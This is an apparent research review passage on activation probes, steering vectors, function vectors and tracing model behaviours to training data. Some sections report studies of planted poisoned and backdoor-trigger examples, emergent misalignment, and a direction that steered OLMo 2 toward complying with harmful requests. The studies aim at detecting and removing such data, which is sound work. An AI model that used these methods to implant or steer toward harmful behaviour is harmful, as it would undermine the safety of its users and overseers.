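These results contradict the simplest version of the shared-geometry view, in which a probe and a steering vector are the same direction. They fit better with a version that includes a conversion between the two. For truthfulness, a formula based on the mean difference gave roughly the right steering effect for a range of directions in Llama and Qwen. The formula failed in Gemma and partly failed for sentiment. In Gemma 2 2B, the mean difference for invented entities had the wrong sign for refusal.

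Those who think the methods answer different questions are right that high probe accuracy doesn't justify a claim about control. But the transfer experiments also show that probe results and steering results are related. The results most support the view that each method measures a response to a small change, because the direction derived from the model's gradients steered best in the one experiment that included it. Poupart and colleagues found the same in their grid world. Neither experiment steered a text-only language model, so this support is provisional.

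A little algebra shows what is at stake. For a small step $v$, the change in behaviour is about $g\cdot v$, where $g$ is the gradient of the behaviour with respect to the activation. The side effect is about $\tfrac12 v^\top F v$, where the matrix $F$ records how strongly each direction disturbs predictions on neutral text. Maximising the first while holding the second fixed is the same problem as finding the best detector, and has a solution of the same form:

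$$v_{\text{steer}}\propto F^{-1}g,\qquad w_{\text{detect}}\propto\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

The detector depends only on how the activations are distributed, while the steering vector depends only on how the later layers process them. Training may align the two, but the mathematics doesn't require it. Dual steering, which Park, Nief and colleagues proposed for the last layer, has the form of the first expression.

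An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by comparing pairs of vectors that have the same component along the mean difference and the same side effect, but different values of $g\cdot v$. If both vectors in a pair steer equally well at the strengths people use in practice, the activations alone can predict steering. If the vector with the larger $g\cdot v$ steers better, no probe result can predict steering without information about the later layers. At very small strengths, the vector with the larger $g\cdot v$ steers better by definition, so the test is informative only at larger strengths.

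The researchers would need to compute all the directions from the same prompts they steer on, and measure side effects on task prompts as well as neutral text. They should also ask the model directly about the concept and separately record the behaviour that is supposed to depend on it. In the Norlandia example, this would show whether steering failed to change what the model represents about the country, or changed it without affecting whether the model answers.

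## Do function vectors and task vectors fit with concept directions?

Researchers can make a model give the opposite of a word by inserting a single vector, much as they can make a review more positive by adding one. But sentiment and truthfulness are properties of a text, while giving an opposite is a task, so it is unclear whether function vectors and in-context task vectors are also concept directions. If they are concept directions for tasks, the geometry of probes and steering vectors should apply to them too. A combined account has to treat them separately if they instead start a computation without representing anything.

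### Building a function vector for antonyms

Todd and colleagues begin with prompts that show a few pairs of opposites and end with a new word, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →". They run the model on many of these prompts and average each attention head's output at the last token, which gives $\bar a_{\ell j}$ for head $j$ in layer $\ell$.

They then shuffle the answers, so that the prompt reads "hot → small, big → cold, clean →". The examples no longer follow a rule, and the model becomes less likely to answer "dirty". Next, they run the model on the shuffled prompt again but replace the output of one head with its average from the intact prompts. The head's causal indirect effect is the change in the probability of the right answer:

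$$\text{CIE}_{\ell j}=P(\text{dirty}\mid\text{shuffled},\ a_{\ell j}:=\bar a_{\ell j})-P(\text{dirty}\mid\text{shuffled})$$

If restoring a head raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.16, its effect is 0.06. Averaging this effect over prompts and tasks gives each head's average indirect effect. In GPT-J, function vectors use the 10 heads, out of 448, with the largest average effects. The function vector for antonyms is the sum of these heads' average outputs on antonym prompts. Every task uses the same 10 heads, and only their average outputs differ.

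Todd and colleagues added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. Across six tasks, including antonyms, it raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the largest Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only words that the model got right when given ten correct examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym 67.7% of the time with the vector and 0.3% without it.

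For comparison, they added the whole average activation from the prompts with examples, which raised accuracy without examples only to 9.5%. This average is not a mean difference, because nothing has been subtracted from it. To get a mean difference from the same prompts, one would subtract the average activation on the shuffled prompts. Both kinds of prompt end in the same token, so the vector at the start of the residual stream cancels, and what remains is a sum over all the blocks up to layer $\ell$:

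$$\Delta\mu_\ell=\sum_{k\le\ell}\Big[(\bar m_k-\tilde m_k)+\sum_j(\bar a_{kj}-\tilde a_{kj})\Big]$$

Here $m_k$ is the output of the feed-forward block in layer $k$, and the tildes mark averages on the shuffled prompts. The mean difference includes every head and every feed-forward block, whether or not it affects the answer. The function vector includes only the chosen heads, but subtracts nothing from their outputs.

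| | Average output, correct examples | Average output, shuffled examples | Effect of restoring the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | "Dirty" becomes more likely |
| Head B | (0, 4) | (0, 1) | None |

The function vector is head A's output, (3, 1). The mean difference is (2, 0) + (0, 3) = (2, 3), and its cosine with the function vector is 0.79. The function vector includes the baseline (1, 1) that head A produces even when the examples are useless, while the mean difference includes the (0, 3) from head B, which has no effect on the answer. Subtracting the baseline from head A's output and leaving out head B would give (2, 0), which contains neither.

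In 2024, Brumley and colleagues compared function vectors with in-context vectors, which, like most concept directions, come from differences between whole activations. Function vectors did better on tasks that need a precise answer, and in-context vectors did better at shifting general behaviour.

### Why the antonym vector is not a step between words

Under the simplest form of the linear representation hypothesis, adding a gender vector moves "king" towards "queen". Adding one fixed vector can't turn words into their antonyms in the same way. If adding $v$ to the vector for "big" gave "small", adding it to "small" would have to give "big". Then $\text{big}+2v=\text{big}$, so $v$ would be zero. Todd and colleagues make this argument for any task that leads back to the starting word when repeated.

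Measurements suggest that function vectors do more than move the model's activations a fixed step towards the answer. They work best in early and middle layers and have almost no effect in late ones, where a fixed step should still work. The logit lens decodes GPT-J's antonym vector into words such as "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate", which suggest opposition in general. A second vector, built to match the original's top 100 tokens, produced antonyms only 4.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the original.

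But a task can still have a direction of its own, provided that later layers use it to decide what to do with the word. Let $x$ be 1 for "big" and −1 for "small", and let another coordinate, $g$, be 0 if the task is to repeat the word and 1 if it is to give the opposite. Suppose that later layers compute

$$y=(1-2g)\,x.$$

Adding 1 to $g$ is the same straight step in activation space for both words, but it changes the output from 1 to −1 for "big" and from −1 to 1 for "small". The derivative of $y$ with respect to $g$ is $-2x$, which averages to zero over the two words, so averaging the output's gradients would miss the direction. The score of the correct antonym, $-xy=2g-1$, rises with $g$ for both words, so its gradient would reveal the direction. The argument about "big" and "small" therefore rules out a fixed step from each word to its antonym, but not a concept direction for the task.

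Some function vectors can also be added and subtracted like concept directions. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "give the capital of the first country in the list", added the one for "copy the last item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The resulting vector should make the model name the capital of the last country. GPT-J did so 60% of the time with this vector, 15% with a function vector extracted for the combined task, and 32% when given ten examples in the prompt. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, where GPT-J was right 6% of the time, compared with 45% when given examples.

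### Heads that cause the behaviour and heads that represent the relation

If the antonym vector represents a concept, it should be much the same whether the prompt is in English or French, open-ended or multiple-choice. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms, and cause and effect. They wrote prompts for each relation in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended in another language, and multiple-choice English. They used a small and a large version of both Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families from 2024.

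One ranking of the attention heads used their average indirect effect over all three formats. The other used whether a head's outputs had higher cosine similarity for pairs of prompts with the same relation than for other pairs, whatever the prompts' formats. The invariant concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the top heads in this second ranking.

The top five heads in the two rankings did not overlap in any of the four models, and the top 20 shared between zero and four heads. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that largely separate mechanisms drive behaviour and represent relations. Longer lists show more of a connection. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 100 heads in the two rankings shared 28, while two random lists of 100 from its 1,024 heads would share about ten. A head that affects the answer is therefore still more likely than average to represent the relation consistently.

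In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90, even though most pairs came from different relations. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The missing baseline may partly explain this result, which looks like strong evidence against a shared direction for antonyms. If each vector is the sum of a format part and a perpendicular relation part, a cosine of 0.90 between relations means that the relation part makes up about a tenth of the squared length. If the format parts were also perpendicular to each other, the cosine between formats would be only about 0.10, even with an identical relation part in both.

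In another experiment, they replaced a head's output in a shuffled open-ended English prompt with that head's average output from multiple-choice prompts. For the best head, this raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23, which suggests that the formats do share something useful. Subtracting each format's average output before comparing the vectors would show how much the formats share.

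To test steering, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three English antonym pairs followed by two translations from English into French. Without steering, the model normally continues with a translation. For "salty", the large Llama gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and the antonym "sweet" 2%. The table shows which token's probability rose most when they added a vector for antonyms, and by how many percentage points.

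| Prompts that the vector came from | Function vector | Invariant concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended French | Start of a French antonym, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice English | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The other relations mostly showed the same trade-off, with function vectors having larger effects when the formats matched and invariant concept vectors being more consistent when they differed. In Spanish prompts, an invariant concept vector taken from English prompts made the model give Spanish antonyms, so the vector does not seem to be specific to English. These steering results are better evidence than the similarities between the vectors, because the heads were chosen for having similar outputs across formats. The antonym results may be inflated, though, because antonym prompts were also used to choose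 the steering strength and the number of heads.

The invariant concept vector had almost no effect in prompts without examples. It can strengthen a task already in the prompt, but it can't start one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the invariant heads may recognise the task while the function-vector heads carry it out, or that the invariant heads may be a backup that is unnecessary for ordinary prompts.

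*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) scored heads by their causal effect over 37 tasks and found evidence that induction heads, which continue repeated text, can develop into function-vector heads during training. Opiełka and colleagues cite this finding but did not study how the invariant heads develop.

### Instructions, examples and position in the prompt

A user can also ask for capital cities with an instruction instead of examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) built function vectors from such instructions in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* In place of shuffled examples, they used text that was about as long and as probable as the instruction but gave no information about the task. In the best models, instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples or instructions from below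 20% to above 50%.

They then compared the 20 heads that mattered most for instructions with the 20 that mattered most for examples. The two lists shared seven heads in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Random lists would share fewer than one on average, so the mechanisms overlap, but most of the heads differ. Heads chosen with instructions usually produced a reasonable function vector from their outputs on examples, but heads chosen with examples worked less well with their outputs on instructions.

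Adding the function vectors from instructions and examples together usually raised accuracy more than adding either one alone. Davidson and colleagues take this as a sign that the two vectors carry different information. In some models, however, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from adding a larger vector. They conclude that instructions and examples do not produce a common representation that function vectors can capture, though they accept that another method might find one.

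A function vector is usually an average over many prompts, which hides differences between them. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracts a separate function vector from each prompt and tests whether that vector is enough to get the model to perform the task on a prompt that gives no information about the task.

The vectors also depend on which token position researchers take them from. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied this in Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. They trained linear decoders to identify, from the activation at a single token, which of 14 tasks a prompt demonstrated. They also inserted activations from different tokens into prompts without examples to see which made the model do the task.

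The decoders could identify the task throughout the prompt, but only activations from certain tokens, mainly the colon just before an answer, made another run do the task. At that colon, more examples gave better vectors for 12 of the 14 tasks. The exceptions both involved counting, and vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy the examples themselves gave. Li and colleagues also found that harder tasks, such as those that require tracking a state, depend on information spread over several tokens, so a single vector can't represent every task.

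This resembles the gap between detecting a concept and steering it. However, the decoders may have relied on the vocabulary of the prompts. If a prompt is full of country names, a decoder can identify the task from almost any token, whether or not the model represents the task. A stricter test would use tasks with the same input words, such as giving antonyms and giving synonyms of the same adjectives.

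*Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) splits a single in-context task vector into a task-recognition component, a task-learning component and a residual. Task recognition means identifying a task the model already knows, while task learning means working out from the examples which inputs go with which labels. The method constructs an axis for each from the geometry of the candidate labels. Adjusting the strengths of the two components improved performance on the task. This supports the idea that task vectors are sums of meaningful directions, as many steering vectors seem to be. Because the axes come from candidate labels, the method suits classification better than a task like antonyms, where almost any word could be the answer.

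### Steering when the logit lens cannot find the answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the largest test of whether these vectors carry over to new wording. It covers 12 tasks, six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and eight templates for each task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". Each template's vector is tested on the other seven templates, which gives 56 ordered pairs for each task and model, or 4,032 in all. Nadaf calls these function vectors, but they are mean differences between activations on prompts with examples and on prompts without them.

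Changing the template usually made little difference to accuracy. In Llama 3.1 8B, antonym vectors were 74% accurate both on their own template and on others, though accuracy for translation into Spanish fell from 83% to 66%. Subtracting activations from prompts with the same template may have removed most of the format from these vectors. The test was also easier than the one by Opiełka and colleagues, because every template was open-ended and nearly all of them named or described the task, so the vectors may only have strengthened an instruction already in the prompt.

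Nadaf then used the logit lens to check whether the answer was readable before steering. For each of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering counted as successful if accuracy with the vector exceeded 10%. The answer counted as readable if the right token was among the lens's top ten in more than 10% of cases at the best layer.

| | Steering worked | Steering failed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
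| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf expected to find answers that were readable but resistant to steering. More often, steering worked but the answer was not readable. The widest gap discussed for a factual task was for capital cities in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering reached 88% accuracy but the logit lens found the right token in only 5.6% of cases. Nadaf concludes that the vectors carry instructions for a computation rather than pointing towards answers.

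The scoring may explain part of this gap. The 5.6% was measured at the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's own prediction of the next token. With steering, the figure never rose above 7.8% at any layer that Nadaf reports, although the generated text usually contained the capital. The steering test counted an answer anywhere in the next five tokens, while the logit lens test counted only the answer's first token in the next position. The capital may often have come a token or two later, or the model may have split its name into unexpected tokens.

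The logit lens is also only one way to read an activation. Nadaf trained a small nonlinear network on the same activations, and it recovered the answer in five of the ten unreadable cases. Three of the other five were about the colours of objects. So few colours are possible that a network trained on shuffled labels did at least as well in those three cases, so the test can't show whether the activations contain the answer. Rescaling each coordinate before applying the logit lens closed only one of the 14 gaps counted in that analysis. Nadaf did not report results for an ordinary linear probe, so the results do not show that the information was available only in nonlinear form.

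More importantly, all these readouts test for the answer, such as "Paris". A concept direction for "name the capital" would not read out as "Paris" either, because the model still has to look up the capital of the country in the prompt. We would therefore expect the readouts to miss the answer before steering whether the vector describes the task or merely triggers it.

Success also varies widely between models. Vectors for naming a word's category, such as "fruit" for "apple", gave 8.5% accuracy in base Llama 3.1 8B and 90.2% in base Gemma 2 9B. Nadaf cites a 2025 study by Da Silva and colleagues, which tested 36 models and found that the reliability of function vectors differs substantially between model families. A theory of task vectors based on one model family may therefore not apply to others.

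### Is a task vector a concept or a trigger?

Some evidence supports treating tasks as concepts. Linear decoders can identify a task, some function vectors combine by addition, and invariant concept vectors work across formats and languages. Other evidence suggests that function vectors act as triggers, because the vectors that start a task seem to differ from those that represent it most consistently. Invariant concept vectors have little effect when the prompt contains no examples, and activations from which the task can be decoded often can't transfer it to another prompt.

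The trigger reading currently fits function vectors somewhat better, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Format may explain much of the difference between function vectors from different prompts, and vocabulary much of the decoders' success. The two readings are compatible in principle. In the example with "big" and "small", the coordinate $g$ describes the task and also starts the computation, because later layers use it. The readings lead to different predictions about text that concerns antonyms but doesn't ask for one.

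Researchers could compare antonyms and synonyms of the same adjectives, so that the adjectives alone can't identify the task. From the same prompts, they would compute a linear probe, a mean difference and a function vector with each format's average removed. They would then measure these directions in prompts that call for an antonym and in stories where a pupil recites pairs of opposites. If the task is represented as a concept, its direction should appear in both, and adding it should make the model produce antonyms in a prompt without examples (the probe would need converting first). If the direction only triggers antonym production, it should appear only where the model is about to produce an antonym.

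A further test would be to remove the function vector's direction from the model's activations on prompts with examples. If the model stopped giving antonyms but a newly trained probe could still tell antonym prompts from synonym prompts, the model would be representing the task separately from the signal that starts it. If the probe also failed, the same direction would probably both represent the task and start it.

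## Can directions in activations be traced to training data?

None of the conversion rules so far connects a direction in a model's activations to its training documents. Influence functions start from those documents, but they usually predict the probability of one text. If that text is an answer flattering a user about their lasagne, the most influential examples may be recipes rather than examples of flattery. To avoid this, *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probability of the answer with the model's activation along a concept direction, such as one for flattery.

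### From an influence function to a probe score

Let $a(q)$ be the activation at some layer for a query $q$, a text in which the model shows the behaviour. Let $v$ be the concept direction, which can come from a linear probe, a mean difference or a sparse autoencoder. The goal is to predict the projection $v\cdot a(q)$.

By the chain rule, the gradient of this projection with respect to the weights is $J_q^\top v$, where $J_q$ is the Jacobian of $a(q)$ with respect to the weights. In the same way, the gradient of the loss on a training example $z$ is $J_z^\top g_z$, where $g_z$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the activation. (Only the weights up to the chosen layer matter, since later ones cannot change the activation.) Putting both gradients into the influence function gives Concept Influence:

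$$\mathcal{I}_v(z)=-\,v^\top J_q\,H^{-1}J_z^\top g_z$$

A positive score means giving $z$ more weight would raise the projection. Kowal and colleagues then simplify the formula step by step until only a probe score is left. In the table, $x$ is the prompt in the training example, $y$ its answer and $y'$ the answer the model would give by itself.

| Simplification | Resulting score | When it would be exact |
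|---|---|---|
| Set the Hessian to the identity | $-v^\top M g_z$, with $M=J_qJ_z^\top$ | The loss curves equally in every direction |
| Set $M$ to the identity | $-v\cdot g_z$ | Training on any example shifts the query's activation along $-g_z$, by an amount that does not depend on the query |
| Replace the gradient with an activation difference | $v\cdot[a(x,y)-a(x,y')]$ | $-g_z$ points from the model's own answer to the training answer |
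| Leave out the model's own answer | $v\cdot a(x,y)$ | The model's own answers all have the same projection |

*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) introduced the third score, the projection difference. The last score is that of a linear probe without its offset. Kowal and colleagues drop the minus sign early in the derivation. Training moves activations against the gradient, so the projection difference has the right sign only if the minus sign is kept until that step.

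Setting the Hessian to the identity ignores curvature. Other researchers have made the same simplification, with mixed results.

Replacing $M$ with the identity is a bigger step, because $M$ describes how training on one text changes the activation for another. Take a single linear layer, $a=Wx$. One training step on input $x_z$ changes $W$ by a multiple of $-g_zx_z^\top$, so the activation for the query's input $x_q$ shifts by the same multiple of

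$$-g_z\,(x_z\cdot x_q).$$

For this layer, $M$ is the identity multiplied by $x_z\cdot x_q$, which measures how similar the two inputs are. If the inputs are perpendicular, training on the example has no effect on the query. Setting $M$ to the identity drops this factor, so the perpendicular example gets the same score as one whose input matches the query's.

An activation difference is also a different kind of object from a gradient. At the last layer, the softmax equation gives $-g_z$ exactly, as the token vector of the correct next token minus the average token vector under the model's predictions. A probe direction should multiply a shift in activation, and $M$ turned the gradient into such a shift. An activation difference is already a shift, so using one may correct some of the error from removing $M$, but the derivation doesn't show that this shift is similar to the one $M$ produced.

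Leaving out the model's own answer matters when the model already does what the data would teach. Suppose the training answer to prompt A scores 7 for flattery and the model's own answer scores 6, while for prompt B the scores are 5 and 1. Training on B would change the model more, and the projection difference ranks B first because it is 4 for B and 1 for A. The probe score ranks A first because it counts only the training answers, which score 7 and 5.

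Kowal and colleagues call the scores that take less compute first-order approximations of Concept Influence. A first-order Taylor approximation gets more accurate as the change gets smaller, but replacing a matrix with the identity doesn't guarantee this. The derivation therefore gives the conditions under which a probe score would rank examples as an influence function does, and experiments are needed to show how well the score works when those conditions fail.

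### Finding planted examples

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, such as code with security holes, can make it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen 2.5 7B on biased and invented political opinions, for example, and it answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon.

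The study used four datasets, covering political opinions, medical advice, computer code and school maths. In each, half the answers were sound and half were flawed. The concept directions were persona vectors for "evil" and "sycophantic". A persona vector is a mean difference for a character trait. To compute one, researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then its opposite, keep the answers in which a judge model detects the intended behaviour, and subtract one set's average activation from the other's.

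Kowal and colleagues ranked the training examples with each method, removed those at the top and fine-tuned the model again. A judge model then scored the model's answers from 0 to 100 for the trait. In every setting, removing the top examples lowered the trait score substantially. Training only on the top 10 to 20% could produce a more evil model than training on the full mixture. With the code dataset, the evil score was about 1 after training on the full mixture and about ten times as high after training on the selected examples.

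Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on both traits. The scores that take less compute did well on opinions and medical advice, which are close to the questions that test for evil, but less well on maths, where the probe score sometimes failed entirely. This is probably because a wrong sum does not seem evil, so its activation has little projection on the evil direction, whatever effect training on it would have. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice. Qwen's answers were already slightly sycophantic before fine-tuning, so subtracting the projection of those original answers may have helped, as in the example with prompts A and B.

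In these rankings, the choice of target seems to matter at least as much as the simplifications. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions use the same curvature and differ only in the quantity they predict, but their scores correlated at just 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. Concept Influence and the two simplified scores all use the direction $v$, and they almost always correlated more with each other than the simplified scores did with influence functions.

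The projection difference and the probe score are also much faster to compute than Concept Influence. For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, the projection difference 142 and the probe score 57. The projection difference is the slower of the two because the model has to write its own answer to every prompt. The time for Concept Influence does not include computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is wider.

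Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. This raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they used only the 5% of conversations that the probe ranked as safest, the model still scored 67 for following instructions but only 0.8 for evil. The evil score rises with the amount of data, so the lower score may come partly from using less data.

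Li, Zhao and colleagues (*Where Did It Go Wrong?*, 2025) keep more of the original formula. They describe each example by two vectors, the activation at the last token of the prompt and the loss gradient at the first token of the answer. They join these into one vector and compare examples by cosine similarity. For the linear layer above, with a loss as the target, the influence would be the similarity of the inputs multiplied by the similarity of the gradients, whereas this method adds two comparable quantities.

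In Llama 2 7B, 99.6% of the top 100 examples were harmful examples that the researchers had planted, compared with 42.5% for the best gradient method they tested. For a backdoor, a trigger phrase that makes the model give a planted answer, the figures were 99.9% and 8.5%. But the test prompts contain the same trigger as the planted examples, so their activations may be similar for that reason alone. These figures also measure how many planted examples a method finds, which may not match how much removing those examples changes the model's behaviour.

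### A harmful behaviour that nobody planted

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a behaviour that arose in ordinary training. They used OLMo 2 7B, whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. After the last stage of training to imitate example answers, the model refused harmful requests. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of answers to make the accepted one more likely and the rejected one less likely. After this stage, the model sometimes complied when a harmful request came with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words", but it still refused without the extra instruction.

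To find the cause, they collected 150 prompts on which the model refused before preference training and complied after it. For each prompt, they subtracted the average activation on the refusal from that on the harmful answer, and then averaged the differences to get a direction $b$. A training pair with prompt $x$, accepted answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$ gets the score

$$\cos\left(b,\ a(x,y^+)-a(x,y^-)\right).$$

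This is close to the projection difference, except that it uses the rejected answer instead of the model's own. All activations come from the model before preference training. Adding $b$ to that model's activations raised harmful compliance from 0% to 29% on prompts with the extra instruction and had little effect on prompts without it. So the direction that ranked the training data was also a steering vector for the behaviour.

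Xiao and Aranguri then removed the highest-ranked of the 378,341 pairs, or switched their accepted and rejected answers, and repeated the preference training. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on 120 test prompts. Without any change to the data, the figure was 7.63%.

| Method | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 4.96 |
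| Gradient method (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 2.51 |
| Language-model judge of toxicity | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.73 |
| Probe direction $b$ | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 1.66 |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen with the probe direction cut the behaviour by 63%, and switching them cut it by 78%. Switching random pairs cut it by 35%, so it is fairer to compare the rate after probe-chosen switching (1.66%) with the rate after random switching (4.96%), a reduction of two thirds. Switching 30,000 pairs also lowered accuracy on school maths from 72.5% to about 68 or 69%, however the researchers chose the pairs.

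The ranking of the methods is less certain than the effect. The three results for random removal range from 6.67% to 8.18%, probably because of variation between training runs, so differences of less than a percentage point between methods may be chance. The gradient method reached 3.10% after removing 12,000 pairs, almost as low as the probe reached after removing 30,000. The probe was the weakest of the three methods when only 3,000 pairs were removed.

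The content of the top-ranked pairs makes it plausible that they caused the behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a web version of the study, includes an example in which the prompt asks for a poem mocking a public figure's looks, the accepted answer complies and the rejected one refuses. The answers came from 20 models and were graded by another language model. Removing every pair whose accepted answer came from one of the four models most common among the top-ranked pairs reduced the behaviour to 2.33%. A variant that scored each pair by its closest match among the 150 differences reduced it to 1.17%.

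Ranking all the pairs with the probe cost about \$30, compared with \$320 for the gradient method and \$500 for the judge. These figures exclude the search for the 150 prompts, in which Xiao and Aranguri generated 100 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without the extra instruction, from two versions of the model, or 3.2 million answers in total. The probe and the gradient method use the same 150 prompts, so the exclusion doesn't affect the comparison between them. The judge doesn't use those prompts, so the exclusion makes the other two methods look less expensive relative to it than they were.

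### When removing data changes nothing

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee report that filtering the training data failed for most of the behaviours they studied. They first checked their methods on a mixture of 6,000 planted examples of reckless financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, and 6,000 ordinary conversations. They used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove, then fine-tuned the model again.

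| Method | Removed examples that were financial advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Linear probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

The activation-shift method measures how fine-tuning moved the activations on prompts that elicit the behaviour, and ranks training examples by whether their own activations moved the same way. It removed fewer of the financial examples than EK-FAC, but the retrained model gave only half as many misaligned answers as the one retrained after EK-FAC filtering. Some bad examples therefore seem to matter more than others, although each method was tested with only one retraining, so the difference could be due to chance. EK-FAC did little better than random removal,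 which lowered misalignment by almost five percentage points just by shrinking the dataset.

Rosser and Lee then applied the same methods to seven broader behaviours of OLMo 3 7B. These included using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid and refusing harmful requests. They fine-tuned the model on about 25,000 examples, removed the 10% or 25% that each method ranked highest for a behaviour, and fine-tuned again from the same starting point. No method reliably beat random removal, except for refusal.

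Only about 50 of the examples, or 0.2%, combined "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern". Removing the 2,500 highest-ranked examples could have eliminated all of these, but the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. Deleting every bold mark from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold type. When Rosser and Lee trained only on coding problems, all the behaviours except refusal still appeared, though some were weaker.

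The refusal results are consistent with specific examples having taught the model to refuse. Refusal did not increase when the model trained only on coding problems, but it came back when Rosser and Lee added the examples that the probe or the judge had ranked highest for refusal.

They offer two explanations for the other behaviours. The effect may be spread thinly over all the data, so that no small part is responsible. This is possible because fine-tuning on number sequences can transmit a trait that has no apparent connection to the numbers. Or the model may already have learned the behaviours as part of an assistant persona, and almost any fine-tuning on chat data brings out the whole persona.

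Rosser and Lee favour the persona explanation. OLMo 3's earlier training included 100 billion tokens rich in maths, code, instructions and reasoning, some of them from the same source as the fine-tuning data. When they started the original model's answers with "Okay," it behaved more like the fine-tuned model. Filtering also worked somewhat better on a version not yet trained on those 100 billion tokens. But the explanation doesn't cover every case, because their tests suggest that fine-tuning did teach the model to validate feelings, and filtering still failed to remove this behaviour.

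The setup may also have hidden real effects. Rosser and Lee used 1% of the fine-tuning data and a low-rank adapter, and only 49% of the resulting model's answers were usable as an assistant's, compared with 98% for the published model. Models that scored lower on a behaviour often scored lower as assistants too. For example, one probe seemed to remove references to ethical theories, but the model from that training run barely worked as an assistant. The judge's prompt may also not have suited every behaviour. Apart from the scoring rubric, it was the same for all of them, and it covered deference and avoiding disagreement, which have little to do with behaviours such as using bold type.

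The two clearest successes in tracing behaviour to real training data concern whether a model refuses harmful requests. Preference data for OLMo 2 contained direct contrasts between complying and refusing, and refusal was the only OLMo 3 behaviour that depended on identifiable examples. It is not yet clear whether probes can trace other behaviours that arise without planted data.

### Directions that exist before fine-tuning

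If fine-tuning brings out a persona instead of teaching it, the persona's direction should exist before fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, 2026) looked for it in 17 versions of OLMo 3 7B saved during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. These versions do not follow instructions, so the researchers gave them a description of a character ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and had them continue the story.

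Researchers could compute working persona vectors after 0.22% of pretraining. Earlier versions of the model wrote too incoherently for the method to work, so the directions may form even earlier. The vector for evil reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour still barely worked at the end of pretraining.

Vectors from early versions also steered the finished chat model, even though their cosine with the vector from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. That is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it corresponds to an angle of more than 70 degrees. The sentiment vectors that Sadeghi and Becker moved between models also steered despite a low cosine.

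These results fit Rosser and Lee's preferred explanation but do not test it, because the two studies examined different behaviours. They also show a limit of Concept Influence. Because it keeps $v$ fixed, it can rank the fine-tuning examples that push a model along the evil direction, but it cannot identify the documents that created the direction, which may lie near the beginning of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found when the directions formed but did not identify the documents responsible.

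### Documents that shape attention heads

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traces attention heads, rather than directions, to individual pretraining examples. It uses the ordinary influence function with two changes. It predicts a score for how well the head performs its role, and it includes only the head's own weights in the gradients and the Hessian. The second change leaves out indirect effects, such as those of a document that changes an earlier head on which this one depends.

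Researchers studied induction heads, which continue repeated text, and heads that attend to the previous token, in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. They computed the influence of every training example from the period in which the heads form. Then they retrained the models through that period, either ignoring the most influential examples (at most 10%) or showing them more often. The heads formed later when these examples were ignored and earlier when they were repeated. Doing the same with random examples had almost no effect.

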